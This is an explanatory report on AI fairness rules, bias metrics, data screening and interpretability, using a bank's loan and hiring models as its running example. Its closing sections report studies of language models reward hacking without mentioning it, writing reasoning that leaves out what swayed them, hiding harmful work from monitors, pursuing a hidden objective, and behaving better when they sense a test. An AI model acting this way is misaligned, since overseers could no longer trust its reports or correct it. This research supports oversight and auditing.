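A bank's loan model can be secure against attack and still reject recent immigrants who would have repaid, if it was trained on records in which staff marked immigrants' late payments more strictly than other customers'. AI governance frameworks call this harmful bias. Most tell organisations to check their data and results for it, but don't specify how equal the results must be.

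### What the frameworks require

NIST divides bias into three categories, all of which could arise if the bank trained a second model on its recruiters' past decisions to choose which job applicants to interview. Systemic bias comes from the practices of institutions and society. If the bank recruited for decades through a few expensive schools, its records contain few successful applicants from anywhere else. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples. If the records include only a dozen successful applicants from some group, the model learns little about what makes a good applicant from that group. Human-cognitive bias arises in how people build a system and interpret its output. For example, an interviewer who sees an applicant's low score may start looking for faults.

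NIST notes that all three kinds of bias can occur without any prejudice or intent to discriminate. Cleaning the data would not help with the interviewer, and it would help with the schools only if someone noticed the gap. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, partly because ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications.

The EU AI Act treats both recruitment and lending as high-risk uses, so Article 10 will apply to both of the bank's models from December 2027. Providers must record where their data came from and how they prepared it. They must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and work to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess, and as free of errors as possible.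 Article 10 does not specify a measure of fairness or a maximum acceptable gap between groups.

China's framework is more specific about who needs protection. In version 1.0, TC260 told developers to filter training data and verify outputs to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health. US federal employment law does not prohibit discrimination based on occupation or home region. TC260 also traced bias to data labelers, who may work from incomplete guidelines or make mistakes.

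The framework is voluntary, but China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI services contain almost the same list. Under a TC260 document of February 2024, providers of these services check their training data by manually reviewing at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 per cent must be free of 31 listed risks, including discriminatory content. This is a rare numerical pass mark, but it measures offensive passages in the data rather than unequal decisions, so a model trained on data that passes could still rank applicants from one province last. SESEC notes that TC260's May 2026 ethics guideline creates no new rules.

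### Using sensitive data to detect bias

Testing whether a model treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing each applicant's ethnicity. European data protection law generally forbids companies to process "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original AI Act made an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. A bank that bought its recruitment model from a software company therefore couldn't use the exception, although the software company could.

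The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, replaces Article 10(5) with a wider exception in a new Article 4a. The exception also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The preamble justifies this with the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences, where bias can shut some groups out of a service. Article 4a applies earlier than Article 10, so that providers can look for bias while they prepare for the high-risk requirements.

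The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply to everyone:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse and applies state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes.
- It restricts access to authorised people and documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
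- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties may make it hard to bring in an outside auditor, and the deletion rule suits a single correction better than continuous monitoring. A bank that fixes its model in March and deletes the data has no data to test with when the mix of applicants changes in September. Article 4a also states that the wider exception does not oblige the organisations it newly covers to look for bias.

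### The US revision of the NIST framework

The US federal government has been moving away from parts of this subject. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains a one-line instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from NIST's framework. The line appears in a passage on free speech, which argues that AI bought by the government should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

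*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a White House executive order signed the same day, sets out the case more fully. It argues that DEI puts preferred outcomes ahead of truth and so makes AI less reliable. Its first example is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but it does not regulate models sold to private customers.

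Critics objected to both the instruction and the reasoning behind it. In Andrews' *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, saw no reason to weaken the framework by deleting "some of the real risks that AI poses" and said the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth". In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Sorelle Friedler argued that the plan, though presented as a defence of free speech, would interfere with private companies' decisions about speech. Industry groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the plan as a whole.

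The order's image examples are real failures that support a rule against falsifying facts for the sake of representation. They have little bearing on whether a bank should compare its error rates for different groups, which is a question about accuracy.

How much the revision changes will depend on how NIST reads its instruction. If NIST reads it literally, little would change beyond a passage on diversity in the teams that manage AI risk and the word "equity" in the definition of fairness. But the executive order includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI concepts, and these overlap with two of NIST's three categories of bias. If NIST applies that broader meaning of DEI, the revision could leave only the statistical category.

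NIST has not finished revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March listed the revised framework as still to come, and the web page for the 2023 version has a notice that a new one is in progress. The 2023 passage on fairness and harmful bias is still online.

### Four measures of fairness

To test for bias, an organisation has to choose a metric, whatever wording a framework uses. Let G be an applicant's group, Y the true outcome (1 if the person is suited to the job) and Ŷ the model's decision (1 for an interview).

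Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

If the bank interviews half of all male applicants, it must interview half of all female applicants. The measure ignores Y, so the bank could satisfy it by choosing the best men and picking women at random.

Equalised odds compares people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

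Qualified applicants must have the same chance of an interview whichever of the two groups they belong to, and the same must hold among unqualified applicants. This means the groups have equal false-negative rates and equal false-positive rates.

Calibration concerns the score S that the model gives before anyone applies a cut-off:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Among applicants who score 0.7, 70 per cent should turn out to be suited to the job, whichever group they come from. Otherwise, a recruiter would have to interpret the same score differently for different groups.

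The four-fifths rule is a looser version of demographic parity. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often, and treats a ratio below 80 per cent as a sign of possible discrimination. If the bank interviews 50 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, the ratio is 76 per cent and the bank has to explain the difference. The ratio is unreliable for small numbers. If ten men and ten women apply and the bank interviews five men and four women, it passes, but interviewing one fewer woman would make it fail.

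### The legal position of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. National Law Review explains that American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than others. Disparate impact can be unlawful without proof of intent. An employer that fails the four-fifths test can still defend itself by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.

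In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had been applying disparate-impact law unconstitutionally, including through the Uniform Guidelines. According to the Justice Department's summary, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to balance their numbers, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent.

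Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's proposal to withdraw the guidelines went to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the agency's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and the rule would still let other agencies apply the guidelines.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that civil rights law applies a sensible test to any screening tool: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She adds that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. A model has no intent, and its owner may not know what it has learned, so a biased model may break no rule if only intentional discrimination counts.

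The Justice Department's worry also has some merit. Proving that a test predicts job performance is expensive, and an employer could find it cheaper to adjust its selections until the ratio reaches 80 per cent. But that is a much better reason to make the proof easier than to stop measuring. The opinion does not bind the courts or repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue. Experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep analysing their results by group.

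### Why the measures conflict

An organisation usually can't satisfy every fairness measure at once if the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group with the outcome in question.

Suppose 60 per cent of applicants from group A and 30 per cent from group B are suited to the job. For both groups, the model has a precision of 0.8, so 80 per cent of the people it selects are suited, and a miss rate of 0.2, so it overlooks 20 per cent of suited applicants. These rates give the following numbers for 1,000 applicants from each group.

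| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited | 600 | 300 |
| Suited and interviewed | 480 | 240 |
| Suited but missed | 120 | 60 |
| Unsuited | 400 | 700 |
| Unsuited but interviewed | 120 | 60 |
| All interviewed | 600 | 300 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 8.6% |

An unsuited applicant from group A is more than three times as likely to get an interview as one from group B, so the model fails equalised odds. It also fails demographic parity and the four-fifths rule, because it selects 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other.

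The general formula follows in three steps. In a group with base rate p and miss rate m, the share of all applicants who are both suited and selected is p(1 − m). With precision v, each of these comes with (1 − v)/v unsuited people. Dividing by the unsuited share of the group, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The false-positive rate is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30 for group A and 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 0.086 for group B. If v and m are the same in both groups but the base rate p differs, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the model never selects an unsuited person.

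The bank could raise group B's false-positive rate to 30 per cent by interviewing 150 more unsuited people from that group. Precision for group B would then fall to 53 per cent, and interviewers might start to expect less of applicants from that group. Demographic parity would lead to wrong decisions even with a perfect model. If the bank interviewed 450 people from each group, it would turn away 150 suited applicants from A and interview 150 unsuited ones from B.

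Precision applies to yes-or-no predictions. Its counterpart for scores is calibration, and a similar result holds there. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved it in 2016, and Chouldechova published the formula for false-positive rates soon afterwards. Both were responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, but the recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so a tool with this level of accuracy could not have passed both tests.

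The choice between measures depends partly on whether the recorded base rates are accurate. Equalised odds and calibration both take Y from the records. If the bank's recruiters underrated group B for years, the group's true base rate may be 50 per cent instead of the recorded 30, and a model that matched the false records perfectly in both groups would still satisfy both measures. Demographic parity does not rely on the records, so it is more useful when they are suspect, though harder to justify when they are accurate. The bank therefore has to investigate its data before choosing a measure.

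### Screening a table of applicants

Data screening means examining training data and removing, correcting or reweighting parts of it before training. For example, a bank has 100 past job applications, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. Recruiters judged 36 applicants from group A (60 per cent) and 12 from group B (30 per cent) suitable.

The bank first documents which branches and years the records cover, who marked them and what is missing. It then compares each group's share of the records with its share of the people the model will assess. If group B makes up 40 per cent of both the records and today's applicants, the shares match. This is reassuring about the size of the sample but does not show whether the recruiters' marks were fair.

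A label audit checks the original marks. The bank could remove the names from a sample of old applications and have two experienced recruiters mark the applications again. If they judged 6 of group B's 28 rejected applicants to be suited, the bank could correct those labels, and the group's rate would rise from 30 to 45 per cent. Auditors should also check whether the label measures the right thing.

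In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a model widely used in American health care that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the model underestimated their needs. The cost figures were accurate, so checking the data for errors would not have revealed this bias. Removing it would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from about 18 to 47 per cent. When the researchers trained a model to predict a mix of cost and health instead, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score fell by 84 per cent.

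The bank next looks for proxies, which are inputs that indirectly reveal a protected trait. Deleting the column for sex or ethnicity is not enough if a school, postcode or employment gap reveals the same thing. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". One test is to train a separate model to predict each applicant's group from the other inputs. If it predicts well, the inputs contain proxies, and the bank can find them by removing one input at a time. This test requires the data on group membership that Article 4a regulates.

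After that, the bank can filter out unreliable records or reweight the rest. Reweighting, in a method published by Kamiran and Calders, gives each record the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Of the 100 applicants, 48 were marked as suited, so if group and label were unrelated, group A's 60 records would include 0.48 × 60 = 28.8 suited applicants. They actually include 36.

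| Records | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, suited | 36 | 28.8 | 0.8 |
| A, unsuited | 24 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| B, suited | 12 | 19.2 | 1.6 |
| B, unsuited | 28 | 20.8 | about 0.74 |

With these weights, the suited share is 28.8 out of 60 in group A and 19.2 out of 40 in group B, or 48 per cent in both. The bank keeps every record and changes none of the labels. But the method assumes that the gap in the records should not exist. If a larger share of group A really was suited, the weights would remove a real difference from the data. They also make the model depend heavily on 12 people, so an error in one of their files has more effect. Because the weights are set by group, an American employer using this method might have to defend it against a claim of intentional discrimination.

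Finally, the bank retrains the model and tests its outputs, which is the only step that shows whether the others worked.

### Why clean data can still produce unfair decisions

Suppose the retrained model's only input is whether the applicant holds a professional certificate. In group A, 40 of the 60 applicants hold it, and recruiters marked 32 of those as suited. In group B, 10 of the 40 hold it, and recruiters marked 8 of those as suited. In each group, 4 applicants without the certificate were suited.

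Reweighting lowers the share who were suited from 80 to about 76 per cent among certificate holders and raises it from 16 to about 19 per cent among the others. If the bank interviews everyone with an estimate above 50 per cent, it interviews the same people as before, who make up 67 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B. The training data now satisfy demographic parity, but the decisions are still far from it, with a ratio of 0.38 between the two groups' interview rates.

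The bank then faces the question Burrows raises about screening tools. If the job requires the certificate, the gap may be justified, though the bank could help more people from group B earn one. If the certificate mostly shows who could afford a course, the bank should stop using it and accept that its decisions will match its old records less closely.

The ratio between the groups' pass rates also depends on the cut-off. Suppose group B's scores average half a standard deviation below group A's, with the same bell-shaped spread. A cut-off that passes half of group A passes 31 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.62. If the bank has fewer vacancies and raises the cut-off to pass only the top tenth of group A, under 4 per cent of group B pass and the ratio falls to 0.37, even though the model and its training data haven't changed. A provider that tests for bias at one cut-off therefore can't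 rule it out for a customer that uses another. This is one reason to let the organisations that use a system test it for bias themselves, as Article 4a now does.

### Filtering a web-scale corpus

Most of these steps depend on a table in which each row describes one person and one column holds the outcome. The bank also knows who its applicants are. The text that developers collect to train a language model has none of this. A web page doesn't belong to a group, though it may mention several, and nothing in it corresponds to "suited". The model may serve anyone with an internet connection. The reweighting formula can't be applied without a group and a label for each record.

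Developers therefore usually filter web text by content, for example to remove weapons-related knowledge or planted documents. An early attempt to remove offensive text shows how filtering can go wrong. In 2019, Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) to train a language model called T5, and discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene and sexual terms.

In 2021 Dodge and colleagues reconstructed what a filter meant to remove obscene pages had discarded. It had removed about 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also among the most likely to be removed, although many were neither offensive nor sexual. When the researchers grouped a sample of the discarded pages by topic, only about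 a third fell into mainly sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, science or law.

C4 is now an old dataset, and developers have largely moved from word lists to classifiers that judge a whole passage. Classifiers can repeat the same mistake if the people who labelled their training examples made it. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as they were tweets by others.

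Better filters still involve a trade-off. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 language models on differently filtered data and reported in 2023 that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce it, which is the main evidence in favour of screening. But it also made the model worse at recognising toxic text, a skill useful for content moderation. In 2025 Li and colleagues mixed varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, into the training data of a small model. With some of it included, the model formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, and the researchers could then suppress toxic output more effectively after training. Removing all toxic text from the training data may therefore not produce the least toxic model.

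Mistakes are also harder to correct at this scale. The bank can reread 100 applications in a day and retrain its model in seconds. A developer that finds a faulty filter after training on trillions of words would have to repeat a run that may have cost many millions of dollars, so it is more likely to adjust the finished model's behaviour with further training.

### Language models that only look fair

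Further training of this kind changes what models state about groups. A modern chatbot will normally reject the idea that women are worse at science when asked about it directly. Several experiments have tested whether chatbots' decisions are consistent with such answers.

Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from psychology to test eight models trained to avoid biased answers. The models paired names or groups with words from two lists and, in a separate task, chose between two people for a role. Models that did well on standard bias tests still showed stereotyped associations across race, gender, religion and health. For example, they tended to match women with the humanities and men with science. Asking models to choose between two people revealed more than asking about one person at a time, much as it does with human subjects. However, pairing words differs from making a real decision,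 and psychologists dispute how well the human version of the word-pairing test predicts behaviour.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a more realistic test in which models screened CVs that differed only in names and other signs of race and gender. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the employer and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, and their written reasoning did not mention race or gender.

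This gap runs in the opposite direction from the one most fairness tests check for. It gives some support to the White House's concern that attempts to correct bias can overshoot, although the experiment did not establish the cause. It is also a good reason to measure outcomes by group, since nobody would have found the gap otherwise.

In 2026 Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such hidden influences. For hiring, loan and university admission decisions, their system proposed features that might matter, produced versions of each application with and without them, and flagged those that changed the decision but did not appear in the model's explanation. Besides race and gender, it found that Spanish fluency and the formality of the applicant's writing affected decisions. Neither is a protected trait, so a bank that tested only for protected traits would have missed both, though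 either could be a proxy for national origin or class.

Stronger models have since replaced all those used in these experiments, so the sizes of the gaps may be out of date, but the method will stay useful for longer. An organisation can submit pairs of applications that differ in one respect, using its actual prompts and cut-offs, and count how often the decision changes. This test requires no access to the training data and, if the applicants are invented, no sensitive data about real people.

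Karvonen and Marks also tried to reduce bias while the models ran, which data screening cannot do. They located the directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender and neutralised them. The gaps usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5, with little loss of general ability. This worked even in the realistic settings where instructions had failed, but it requires access to a model's internal workings, which a bank that rents a model over the internet does not have.

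## Explaining and interpreting what a model does

When Karvonen and Marks had language models screen CVs, the models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender, although both had affected some of the decisions. A recruiter who read only those reasons would have seen no sign of this. Most governance frameworks call for explanations and specify whom they should serve, but few address how to check that an explanation is true.

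### What the frameworks ask for, and for whom

In NIST's framework, transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how it made a decision, and interpretability covers why. Suppose the bank's loan model refuses a man who owes a quarter of his yearly income and has one missed payment. A log provides transparency by recording that the system fetched his file, estimated a 23 per cent risk and applied the 20 per cent cutoff. The formula with its three weights provides explainability by showing how the model calculated that risk. A letter provides interpretability by telling him that the missed payment put him over the cutoff.

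NIST advises organisations to tailor descriptions of a model to the reader's role, knowledge and skill, so a bank should give its engineers and its customers different descriptions. NIST also warns that interpretability can conflict with privacy. For example, the bank could justify refusing a loan by describing similar borrowers who defaulted, but this might reveal who they were.

In version 1.0 of China's framework, TC260 called for clear explanations of a system's internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces and output. These explanations mainly serve engineers and officials. TC260 also said they should accurately reflect how the system produced its result, a condition that NIST's passage does not include and that is very hard to meet for a large model. Version 2.0 also lists explainability among its technical measures, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI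 Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, interpret its output. The supplier's instructions must state what the system is for, what could make it less accurate, and which measures help staff interpret the output. The supplier has to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A supplier whose system lacks this ability could argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to make the output interpretable.

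The other duty, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, requires the deployer to explain a decision to the person it affects. If a bank refuses a loan based on a high-risk system's output, and the applicant considers that this harms their fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, with an exception for critical infrastructure. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision.

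Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, this will probably limit its practical effect, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an equivalent. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR right in a case where a mobile operator refused an Austrian a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that produced the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but it may be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator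 or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### Models simple enough to read

The bank's three-weight formula can meet the Court's standard without any special technique. Each missed payment multiplies the model's predicted odds of default by exactly e^0.8, or about 2.2, whoever the applicant is. A clerk can also tell the refused man, equally accurately, that he would have got the loan with debts of 20 per cent of his income instead of 25.

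Other readable models include short lists of if-then rules, small decision trees and additive models. An additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The bank can plot f₁ and see, for example, that risk barely rises until debt reaches half a year's income, then climbs steeply. Because the model adds the curves together, each one shows the whole effect of its input.

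The best-known demonstration of why interpretability matters is from 2015, when Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model's curves showed that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often in the hospitals' records because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have discharged some of its most vulnerable patients. Because the pattern was visible, the researchers could remove it by editing one term.

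People still have to notice such a pattern, and a readable model doesn't always help them do so. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who could see a simple formula for estimating flat prices predicted its output better than people who couldn't. But those who saw the formula were worse at spotting when it was badly wrong about an unusual flat, apparently because they had more information to take in.

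### Dividing an output among its inputs

A bank can keep using a model that is too large to read and explain its outputs one at a time. Attribution methods take a model, one case and a baseline for comparison, and return a number for each input's contribution to the output. The most widely used numbers are Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among the players. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 in a method called SHAP.

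Let N be the set of n inputs and v(S) the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The last bracket is the change in the output from adding input i to the inputs in S. The fraction before it is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The value is therefore the average change in the output from adding input i, taken over every possible order of the inputs.

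Suppose a larger loan model estimates a risk of 0.2 with neither input, 0.5 with an applicant's debts alone, 0.3 with her missed payments alone and 0.8 with both. Two inputs can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Added by debts | Added by missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debts, then missed payments | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Missed payments, then debts | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
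| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.2 and 0.8. Shapley proved that only this method always divides up the full difference, treats interchangeable players equally, gives nothing to a player who never changes the result, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their values in the two games.

A Shapley value is guaranteed to divide credit fairly, but it does not show the applicant what to change. If she cleared her debts, her estimate would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, a drop of 0.5 rather than 0.4, and the bank would still refuse her at a cutoff of 0.2.

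A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion subsets of inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of those subsets. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with data from other people's records. This can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the values then depend partly on how the model treats them.

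### When attributions disagree or mislead

Different methods can give different answers even with two inputs. A simpler method removes one input at a time from the full case and gives the applicant's debts 0.5 and her missed payments 0.3. Another method starts with neither input and adds one at a time, which gives 0.3 and 0.1. The results differ because the two inputs together raise the estimate by 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects. The first method includes that extra 0.2 in both inputs' scores, while the second includes it in neither.

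In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on data that included German loan records. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input had raised or lowered the output. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had seen such disagreements in their own work, and most had no principled way to resolve them. The methods measure slightly different things, so disagreement does not prove that any of them is wrong, but it lets a company choose the explanation that suits it.

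In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested methods meant to highlight the parts of a photograph responsible for a model's answer. When they replaced the model's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, some of the methods still highlighted almost the same areas. Those highlights showed the outlines of objects in the photograph and revealed very little about the model.

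A dishonest company could also exploit the artificial records that attribution software creates. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built a model that decided loans by the applicant's gender but used a harmless rule whenever a record looked artificial. SHAP and LIME, another popular method, query a model mainly with artificial records, so their explanations could present a harmless input as the deciding factor. An auditor who relies only on a company's attributions can therefore miss deliberate discrimination. Testing the model on pairs of realistic applications that differed only in gender would have revealed the discrimination.

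### Looking inside the model

A third family of methods examines what happens between input and output. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers, look for patterns in them and change them to see the effect.

A probe is the simplest tool. It takes the activations *h* from one layer and returns the probability that some property is present:

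p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

This formula has the same form as the loan formula, with thousands of activations in place of debts and missed payments. Researchers find the weights *w* by training on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes on a large open model in 2025. With the cutoff set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive responses in several test scenarios. But a probe can detect only what researchers chose to label, and it may respond to something that merely accompanies deception. Even a successful probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use.

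A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes the same activations, converts them into a much longer list of numbers called features, and tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term makes the autoencoder rebuild the activations accurately, and the second keeps the total size of the features small, which leaves most of them at zero. Each word therefore has only a short list of active features. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

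In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, of which fewer than 300 were typically active at once. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times the usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This experiment is better evidence than a list of passages that activate the feature, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

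Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, shows how features combine to produce a model's answer to one prompt. It replaces parts of the model with more readable components and graphs which features influenced which others. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento.

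The method leaves much of a model's behavior unexplained. The most accurate substitute model predicted the same next word as the original in only about half of cases, so each graph needs correction terms that nobody can interpret. Anthropic's researchers found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take several hours to analyze.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

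An explanation of a model's internals can look convincing but have little practical use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025) by trying to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests in ways absent from the training examples.

Ordinary probes on the raw activations did this almost perfectly, even for disguised requests. A detector that used the single best autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. One that combined about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on disguised ones. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority.

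This was a fair test of one use of autoencoders. It was a hard test because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Autoencoders are more likely to help when nobody knows what to look for. The same team used them to quickly find misleading patterns in its own dataset.

### A model's account of itself

Asking a model for its reasons is much easier than studying its internals, but its explanation may not match how it reached the answer. Anthropic's circuit tracing gave early evidence of this. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by following two paths at once, one that estimated the size of the answer and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

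Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps can omit things that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

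The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omission. Models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

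A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but more complicated behaviour may require written reasoning. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made harmful tasks too hard for models to complete without written reasoning, and the models then struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. Written reasoning is therefore useful for catching a model that plans something elaborate, but it is poor evidence that an irrelevant detail, such as a name on a CV, had no effect on a quick decision.

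### Internal analysis in audits and releases

Anthropic ran a blind audit in 2025 to test whether examining a model's internals helps investigators. Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward systems favour, including adding chocolate to recipes that did not need it. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all succeeded within 90 minutes, one of them with the help of a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. Searching the training data also helped the successful teams, so the result is stronger evidence for giving auditors access than for any one technique.

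Later that year, Anthropic analysed the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as part of its safety assessment before releasing the model. The model had behaved much better than earlier ones in Anthropic's tests, but it also remarked in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated auditor that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour could have been a response to being tested. According to the system card, the report a company publishes with a new model, researchers found that features related to fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these and similar internal patterns and reran the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, though generally no more than its predecessors. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained some but not all of the improvement.

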